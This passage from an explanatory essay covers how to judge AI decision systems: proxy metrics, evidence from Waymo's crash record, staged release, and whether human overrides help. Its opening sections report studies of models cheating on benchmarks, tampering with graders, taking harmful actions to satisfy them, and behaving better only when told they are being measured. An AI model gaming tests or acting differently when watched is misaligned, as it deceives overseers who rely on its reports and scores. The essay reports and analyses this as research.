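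The versions tested had received no safety training, so these figures do not describe how a released product behaves. They are good evidence that training on scores can itself teach a model to look for the grader. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) supports this. A model deliberately trained on exploitable tasks took harmful actions to satisfy graders, yet appeared aligned when no grader was apparent.

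How often models cheat depends heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares the 13.9% with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without the same reinforcement learning, and treats the difference as suggestive evidence about one model family. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an experiment in which some leading models cheated in most cases when given impossible versions of common benchmarks.

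Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat much less on complex tasks than earlier ones. A quick study by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, against about 30% for the next best model. In one test environment, however, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a note that the environment was measuring agents' behaviour. If that result holds more widely, part of the improvement may disappear when the model has no indication that it is being measured.

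Better graders also help. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, 38 of 2,912 trials contained an attempt to exploit the scoring. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the final check used its own clean copy of the code. Like the local controller in Google's data centres, this check was independent of the system it checked. Such a check is much harder to build for a medical recommendation, because no program can establish whether the advice was right.

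### A health algorithm that predicted costs

A proxy can also fail when nobody is gaming it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied commercial software that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The software used predicted health care costs as a proxy for need. Costs are recorded and tend to be higher for sicker people, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

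Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the programme's size is fixed, the bias had excluded about 62% of the Black patients who should have been in it, which fits their statement that it cut the number of Black patients selected by more than half.

The error consistently lowered the scores of one group, so more data would not have averaged it out, and a more accurate prediction of costs would have reproduced it more exactly. Costs are observable and arrive quickly, so they easily pass the first two tests, which may be why they were an attractive target. Enrolment in such programmes is still a research problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses it to illustrate a method for estimating how far an algorithm could improve in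 both accuracy and fairness when the data show only some of the outcomes.

### Goals that nobody measures

Many decisions have several goals, only some of which are easy to count. Economists have studied what happens when an employer rewards only the goals that are easy to count. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with the puzzle of why firms so often pay fixed wages when theory suggests they should pay for results. Its model accounts for fixed wages even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

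Rewarding only the work that is measured can draw effort away from the rest, because workers divide their effort between tasks. Suppose a benefits caseworker splits 40 hours a week between closing cases, which the office counts, and checking that the decisions are right, which it does not. If the office pays a bonus for each closed case, the caseworker loses money for every hour spent checking. The more strongly the caseworker responds to the bonus, the less checking gets done. Under a fixed wage, checking doesn't reduce the caseworker's pay, so professional pride or concern for the claimant can still motivate it.

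An AI system trained to close cases has the same incentive, but developers cannot assume that it has a professional conscience. *EvalSafetyGap* counts neglect of unmeasured quality as a form of reward hacking, alongside tampering with tests. The nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is to optimise less hard, for example by capping the reward so that the system gains nothing by sacrificing everything else for a score above the cap. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case in their theory, although it cannot supply the goals that the measure left out.

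### When people want different things

Even perfect measurement would not settle what a care programme is for. An insurer may want to reduce spending, in which case predicted cost is close to the right target. A doctor may want to help the sickest patients first, while a public health official may want to help those who would benefit most. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows how to judge an algorithm by both its accuracy and how evenly it treats two groups. The data do not determine which algorithm to choose among those that cannot be improved on one of these measures without getting worse on the other.

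In bail decisions, for example, two people can agree on a defendant's risk and still disagree about whether to detain them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes an approach that scores how bad each outcome is, such as a new crime, and how bad each decision is, such as detention. Suppose a defendant has a 15% chance of committing a crime if released. Someone who considers that crime ten times as bad as the detention will detain anyone whose risk exceeds 10%, including this defendant. Someone who considers it only four times as bad will detain only those whose risk exceeds 25%, so they will release this defendant.

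A developer who builds one of these weights into a system takes a side, even if no one notices. The problem is greater when millions of voters disagree about the goal. A system that is uncertain about its objective has some reason to leave the choice to people.

### The case for measured objectives

People follow proxies too, as the cobra breeders did, and a loan officer whose pay depends on the number of loans has a reason to overlook weak applications. The human decisions that a system would replace may therefore rest on a worse proxy that nobody has written down. This is less reassuring about a particular system because, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, the damage depends on how much optimising power goes into the proxy. A system that tries millions of strategies in training is far more likely than a caseworker with a quota to find a loophole that nobody thought to close.

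Designers can also reduce error by combining several measures. If a case averages 4 on two scores whose errors are independent, each with the same variance as the true value, its expected true value is about 2.7, compared with 2 for a single score of 4. With four such scores it is 3.2. However, four scores that all draw on the same spending records would share the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found, and averaging them would keep that bias while making the result look better supported. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that multiple metrics and restrictions follow similar dynamics to a single measure. The later *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) still presents metrics as useful, while accepting that some distortion is unavoidable.

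Hard constraints work best for harms that ordinary software can detect, such as an excessive temperature or a forbidden drug. They are more robust than adding a penalty to the score, because better results elsewhere cannot offset a violation. However, an optimiser will often settle right at the limit, so the limit needs a safety margin. Constraints also cannot rule out harms that nobody can measure. A rule against "unfair" refusals, for example, still needs a measurable definition of unfair.

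The most persuasive reply is that people can inspect an explicit objective and argue about it. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the flaw in the health software because its target was a definite quantity, which they could compare with signs of illness. It would be much harder to show that thousands of doctors were each giving a little too much weight to cost. But outsiders can check an objective this way only if they know the target and have data on the outcomes it was supposed to represent.

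The advantage also shrinks when a model learns its behaviour from scores. Publishing the grader's rules shows what the developers rewarded, but the o3 experiments suggest that a model trying to do the task could earn the same rewards as one trying only to score well. To tell them apart, evaluators need tests in which doing the task and getting a high score require different actions.

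## How much evidence shows that the system decides well?

Even with a good measure of success, a short record can make a bad system look reliable. A system that makes a serious error once in 1,000 decisions will probably get through its first 250 without one. The amount of evidence needed depends mainly on how rare the errors have to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

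(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a system with a higher rate would produce a failure-free record this long less than 5% of the time. For example, 250 prescription renewals without a serious error, the number in the first phase of Utah's pilot, would rule out only error rates above 1.2%. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 such renewals.

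US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculates that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

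A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as people, and more if they were safer, because deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show, before release, that the cars were safe from fatal crashes. Injuries are much easier to test because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without an injury would be enough.

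### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of about 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, or about 183 instead of 1,024.

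Three is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. If Waymo's true rate were high enough to produce an average of nine serious crashes over this distance, it would have had three or fewer only about 2% of the time. Even nine would be 84% below the human figure.

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for where its cars drive, because crash rates vary within a city. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in both. The city average is four, but if Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2.

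Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for unreported ones. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report all of its own to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such correction, which if anything understates Waymo's advantage.

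Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, because police records leave out vehicles that nobody hit. That makes the two sets of data comparable, but it excludes crashes that a Waymo can cause without being touched. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes one from October 2025, when a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV steering around the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

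Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, and found that other drivers' mistakes explained most of them. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In the crashes that Waymo's cars may have contributed to, they had nearly always been too cautious, stopping in a bad place or for too long.

### Who checked it, and on which roads

Waymo chose the methods and has an interest in the result. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, as saying he had not seen any unbiased, transparent analysis of driverless cars' safety. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that third-party studies would be more credible, but that the data are available to anyone who wants to do one.

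In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read the description of each reported crash from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury result is almost the same as Waymo's own, which came from a quite different method.

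The study still relies on crash reports and mileage from Waymo. It also found an advantage of only 35% in San Francisco, perhaps partly because it compared Waymo with the whole urban area without adjusting for the busier streets Waymo drives on. And 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes were empty. Having fewer people at risk of injury benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

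Insurance claims are another source of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving the latest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

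In a safety comparison, the choice of human drivers can matter more than the choice of cars. Average drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and Teoh and colleagues note that the benchmark reflects how people do drive rather than how well they could. That benchmark is the wrong comparison for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver. Miller (2026) rejects a claim by the group Impact NYC that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Waymo says the public data needed for a comparison with taxi drivers do not exist.

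All these results come from a narrow range of roads. Quartz reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand, and Liu adds that most have speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. For this reason, he considers the comparison with human driving unfair. Both Waymo and the IIHS researchers exclude human crashes on freeways, which answers part of his objection. But the record is still weak evidence of how the cars would perform on rural highways or in snow.

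### Fatal crashes

Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for the result to be statistically significant. Zipper counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles and says that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. In one, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn and fell into the road. Another car then hit the motorcyclist, who died in hospital. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a later death in Dallas, where a car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

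Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, divides miles by deaths and finds that Waymo, with two deaths in 127 million miles, has a higher death rate than US drivers, who travel about 80 million miles per death. The arithmetic is right, but two deaths are too few to support the comparison. At the average US driver's rate, the expected number of deaths over the same distance is 1.6, and there would be two or more nearly half the time. The method also counts deaths inconsistently, because a death in a two-car crash counts only once in the national rate, whereas Waymo's figure includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars.

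Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison will need about two billion miles. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March and added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, it would take more than eight years to reach Koopman's figure, though its fleet is growing.

### Why most decisions are harder to test

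Driving produces this much evidence because a fleet makes a great many similar decisions, a crash is obvious within seconds, nearly everyone agrees that a broken leg is a harm, and the police keep records on human drivers. Few other consequential decisions have all of these features.

Prescription renewals are numerous and similar, but a dangerous one may take months to cause harm, and there are no records of doctors' mistakes equivalent to police crash records. A benefits office also handles many similar claims, but it may learn of a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals, so its recorded error rate could fall because fewer people appealed. Lending and bail data have selective labels, meaning that no one can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid or a detained defendant would have returned to court. Other decisions are too rare to provide enough evidence. If a financial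 crisis occurs every 43 years on average, it would take about 129 crisis-free years to show that an AI supervisor did no worse.

By the same rule, an organisation that can accept errors in 1% of cases needs only 300 representative cases without an error, provided that someone can tell which decisions were wrong. Many routine decisions meet these conditions and do not need millions of trials.

The rule also assumes that trials are independent, which isn't true of copies of one system. In April 2026 the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan, leaving robotaxis stopped across the city, some on freeways. Miles driven are a poor measure of this kind of risk, because a million miles on ordinary days do not test how a fleet handles a network failure or a blackout. Only such events count as relevant trials, and a fleet may have been through very few.

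### When old evidence stops counting

A safety record is evidence about the software version that produced it. Koopman says a company could release bad software at any time, and he suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after each major update, counting miles from zero again. Waymo instead combines the miles from all its releases, because separating them by release would weaken the statistics. Waymo evaluates each new release against acceptance criteria before putting it on the road.

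How much a reset would matter depends on the harm being measured. Human drivers would have about ten serious-injury crashes in 50 million miles, which Waymo drives in about three months. If a new version had none over that distance, the rule of three would put its rate below 30% of the human rate, so a company could rebuild this evidence quite quickly. Human drivers would cause about half a death on average over the same distance, so a reset would leave almost no evidence about fatal crashes. A sensible compromise is to combine data across versions for deaths but examine each major version separately for injuries.

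Moving a system to a new domain can matter as much as changing its software. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026. Waymo said the stoppage followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Its hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had provided little evidence about how it would handle construction zones at freeway speed. The same problem arises when a lender trains a system in a boom and uses it in a recession, or when a hospital buys software that another hospital tested on younger patients.

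People also change their behaviour in response to the system. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop for them, more may step into the road without looking. Evidence gathered before this change will then make the system look better than it is.

### Releasing a system in stages

For rare harms, then, developers cannot get enough evidence without releasing the system, and releasing it exposes people to the harms they are trying to measure. A staged release limits this exposure while evidence accumulates:

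1. In a silent trial, the system makes decisions that nobody acts on, and evaluators compare them with people's decisions and with what happened.
2. In supervised use, a person approves each decision or stands ready to take over.
3. In limited use, the system decides alone for a small number of people or in a small area.
4. In wider use, it takes on more cases while monitoring continues.

A silent trial is cheap and safe, but it can't show what would have happened if people had decided differently. Supervised use can make a system look better than it is, because the supervisor prevents some of the harm. Evaluators should therefore count it as a system failure when a supervisor has to step in to prevent harm. Teoh and colleagues did something similar when they attributed crashes to the automation even if a human supervisor had taken over at the last moment to try to avoid them.

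Early stages are usually too small to prove that a system is safe, but they limit the damage if it isn't. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, compared with 20.9 million there in 2024. If its first cars had been ten times as likely as local drivers to have an injury crash, they would have had only one or two in those 74,000 miles.

Moving slowly also causes harm. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good reason to move a system to the next stage once it has outperformed people, but not to skip the stages that would show whether it has. After a substantial change, a system should go back to an early stage. Australia instead put the final version of a care algorithm into use without testing it.

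The organisation needs to set a stopping rule before each stage. Suppose a hospital can tolerate one serious error per 1,000 decisions. It might decide to stop if four occur in the first 1,000. A system that just meets the standard would trigger this rule about 2% of the time, while one with five times that error rate would trigger it about 73% of the time.

Without such a rule, a developer can explain away each failure, announce a fix and start counting again. If the fixes leave the true error rate at one in 1,000, each restart has a 5% chance of reaching 3,000 decisions without an error. Over 20 restarts, the chance that at least one does so is 64%.

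Stopping rules also depend on data that arrive in time. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the current US system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. His researchers had to reduce 1,692 overlapping federal records to 977 incidents and read the descriptions themselves. They published their results in July 2026, about 19 months after the last crash they covered.

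## Does a human power to override improve decisions?

Letting a person override an AI system is the usual remedy for its mistakes, but it can make the results worse when the system is accurate. Reviewers overturn some right decisions as well as wrong ones. Because an accurate system makes far more right decisions than wrong ones, even careful reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct.

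### The override formula

Consider decisions with only two possible answers, such as granting or refusing a benefit. The system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer who checks every case overturns a share *r* of the wrong decisions and a share *f* of the right ones. The error rate after review is:

*e*′ = *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second covers those that the reviewer introduces. Review lowers the error rate if *er* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently if:

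*r*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

Suppose the system in a benefits office gets 2% of its decisions wrong. It makes 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so reviewers must be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one for their overrides to reduce errors. If the system gets 20% wrong, they need only be more than four times as likely.

| System's error rate (*e*) | Wrong decisions overturned (*r*) | Right decisions overturned (*f*) | Errors before review | Corrected | Introduced | Errors after review |
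|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 2% | 200 | 100 | 196 | 296 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 200 | 100 | 49 | 149 |
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 200 | 200 | 196 | 196 |
| 20% | 50% | 2% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 160 | 1,160 |

Reviewers who catch half the errors and overturn 2% of the right decisions raise the accurate system's weekly errors from 200 to 296. Even if they caught every error, overturning 2% of the right decisions would leave the office with only four fewer errors a week than having no reviewers. With the less accurate system, the original reviewers cut weekly errors from 2,000 to 1,160. They reduce total errors whenever the system's error rate is above about 3.8%, so the same staff can be a useful safeguard when a system is new but add errors once it has improved.

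The condition also means that more than half of all overrides must be right. In the table's first row, only 100 of 296 were right. This form of the condition is easier to check, because the office can re-examine a sample of the overridden cases without finding every error the system made.

The result can reverse when some errors do more harm than others. If each corrected error would have done harm *a* and each introduced error does harm *b*, review reduces total harm when *r*/*f* > (1 − *e*)*b*/(*ea*). Suppose a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment. Reviewers who prevent 100 wrongful refusals but introduce 196 wrongful payments reduce total harm, even though the number of errors rises. If they instead prevent 100 wrongful payments and introduce 49 wrongful refusals, they make fewer errors but increase total harm.

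### Experiments with people and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, an AI system and the two together on the same task. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

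An organisation deciding whether to keep its human reviewers needs to compare how well reviewers and AI perform together with how well the AI performs alone. Combining the two improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone where people outperformed the AI, but adding people reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI outperformed them.

Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate the difference. The AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone scored 55% on the hotel reviews and 81% on the birds, while people with the AI scored 69% and 90%. Since the AI was equally accurate at both tasks, the change in accuracy depended on how people used its answers. They added a net four errors per 100 hotel reviews and removed a net 17 per 100 bird pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who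 are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

These experiments predate current AI. As systems improve, there will probably be more tasks where adding a person makes the result worse.

However, the experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the pooled results. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, and only ten papers included conditions in which participants were shown the right answer afterwards. When participants saw the AI's explanations but never the right answer, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the margin of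 uncertainty includes zero. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

Reviewers of consequential decisions often get no feedback either. A caseworker who overturns a refusal may never find out whether the claim was genuine, so the discouraging results may be a fair guide to ordinary practice. Employers could help by telling reviewers how their cases turned out, when the outcome is known.

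Studies in medicine report better results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most of them reported benefits when people and AI worked together. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of patients' health.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

Bail decisions are a good test of human overrides because judges make thousands of them with an algorithm's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

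The law required these judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again. A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one by releasing fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. They could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so they relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges and extrapolated from the judges who released the most people.

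On average, the judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Some 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The remaining 10% outperformed it. The two groups had similar demographics and experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

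Restricting overrides to the best judges would be difficult because, with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to identify them. Judges also had little chance to add anything, since they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. A reviewer who has time to question the person concerned might do better.

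Greater scrutiny did not improve the overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to following the recommendations about as often as before.

### People who caught the errors

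Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better in an accidental experiment. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and from August 2016 a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", which meant staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and examined what staff had done in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

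Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The results supported their judgment. More than half of the underrated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated.

Staff were worse at picking out false alarms. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases that wrongly carried the mandatory label, compared with 34% of all cases that carried it. If investigating were always right when the label was correct, these refusals would improve decisions overall only if nearly half the labels were wrong. But the score was just one consideration, and staff could have good reasons to depart from a correct score.

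De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff could hear the call, could look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The staff's success is therefore weak evidence that reviewers would do as well if they saw only what the system displays or had never done the job without it.

Waymo's early testing also produced a favourable result that is now mainly of historical interest. In 2020 the company published data on 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained operator at the wheel. According to the Daily Herald's *Waymo seeks to calm doubts about driverless cars with data trove*, the cars had 18 contacts with other road users or objects, and simulations suggested that they would have had 29 more if the operators had not intervened. On those figures, the operators prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or 62%.

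The figure depends on Waymo's simulations, which relied on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, and it counts minor bumps as contacts. It also leaves out needless interventions. These usually matter less on the road than in a benefits office, so a high *f* is more tolerable in a test car. Braking for no reason seldom hurts anyone, whereas needlessly overriding a benefits decision can leave a family without income.

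The operators prevented one contact about every 210,000 miles. At 25 miles per hour, that is about 8,400 hours of driving, or four years of full-time work for one person. Staying alert for such a rare event is much harder than catching errors that occur every day.

### Automation bias and its opposite

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because a machine does it better, then ask a person to check the machine. If the machine decides faster and weighs more information than the person can, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

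Human oversight tends to get worse as a system becomes more reliable. An operator who sees a system succeed hundreds of times reasonably concludes that it needs less watching, and then misses the rare failure. Experts are susceptible too, and training does little to prevent this complacency. People watch an unreliable system more closely, so the most dangerous systems for a reviewer are those that are nearly always right but still fail often enough to matter.

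Some human-factors researchers conclude that consequential decisions should not depend on a person monitoring an AI system. They see three alternatives. An organisation can wait until the system is clearly better than skilled people, so that complacency does little damage. It can automate only the parts of a task that a machine does extremely well and leave people with real work on the rest. With great caution, it can use an obviously imperfect tool as a second source of information, because users will remain sceptical of it.

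Complacency changes the office example because *r* is likely to fall as the system improves. Suppose that reviewers of the 2% system catch only 20% of its errors instead of 50%, while overturning the same 0.5% of its right decisions. They correct 40 errors and introduce 49, so the total number of errors rises from 200 to 209. If complacency also makes them overturn fewer right decisions, say 0.2%, they introduce about 20, and review still helps a little. Complacent reviewers therefore often make little difference either way, and an office that relies on them may not realize this.

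Automation bias includes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which they follow bad advice despite evidence against it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. It also cites research in which explanations made people more willing to trust wrong recommendations.

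People can also trust a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and participants earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

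One group decided alone. A second received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. Although the researchers told the third group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate, participants followed the two systems equally often. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led participants to favour men and discriminate against Italians.

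But participants often rejected the AI's advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the result to algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The participants' overrides did not target discrimination. A reviewer who overturns right and wrong decisions at the same rate has an *r*/*f* of 1, and such overrides lower the error rate only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

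De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why some people trust systems too much and others too little. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as working out what is wrong with an aircraft, where there is a fact to discover. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best system is often wrong and each visible mistake reduces people's trust in it. Bail, hiring and lending all involve such forecasts.

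A recommendation can also influence people who don't follow it blindly. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change a decision's consequences for the judge, who might, for example, expect less blame for releasing someone on official advice. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that judges' decisions changed even where the risk predictions stayed the same. A reviewer who sees the system's answer first is therefore not a fully independent check on it.

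### Can review justify a bad system?

Many laws assume that a human power to override can improve decisions. Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms and found that 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that the first kind of policy is easy to evade by adding a person who approves everything, and that the other two require abilities that most studies suggest people lack, though he acknowledges the Allegheny staff as an exception.

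Green's second objection is that human review makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score serves a purpose only if it changes some sentences, and it must then be good enough to deserve that influence.

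Human review can also shift blame onto the reviewers. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators, even though the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to buy and use the system bore more of the responsibility.

He would therefore require an agency to justify a system before using it. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the case. He says that if officials would trust an algorithm only with frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. He does not want agencies to drop human oversight.

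The office example supports his worry. Review prevents the most errors with the system that errs in 20% of cases, and the office could truthfully report that its staff correct 1,000 mistakes a week. But 1,160 people would still receive a wrong decision. If caseworkers without the system would make 800 errors, the office would be better off without it.

The officials and citizens who approve a system under Green's proposal could also misjudge it, but they would be weighing evidence about one system rather than hurrying through thousands of cases. The experiments on feedback suggest that his pessimism about reviewers may be too general, though nobody has yet shown that feedback fixes the problem in a working agency.

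### What error rates leave out

An override can be worth having even if it does not reduce errors. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, links oversight to a broad idea of fairness that includes accountability and empathy as well as freedom from discrimination. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision, and that person must have had the power to change it. But as the Detroit case shows, a formal power to override can turn a junior employee into a scapegoat. An override therefore supports accountability only if the reviewer has real authority and the institution remains responsible for the system it chose.

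Dignity is a separate reason to give humans the power to override. A hearing lets applicants explain circumstances that the form did not ask about to someone who can act on them. Many people would value that even if the decision stayed the same. It requires a person to be available to those who ask, which is much less work than checking every case. Green objects that a right to request review puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right.

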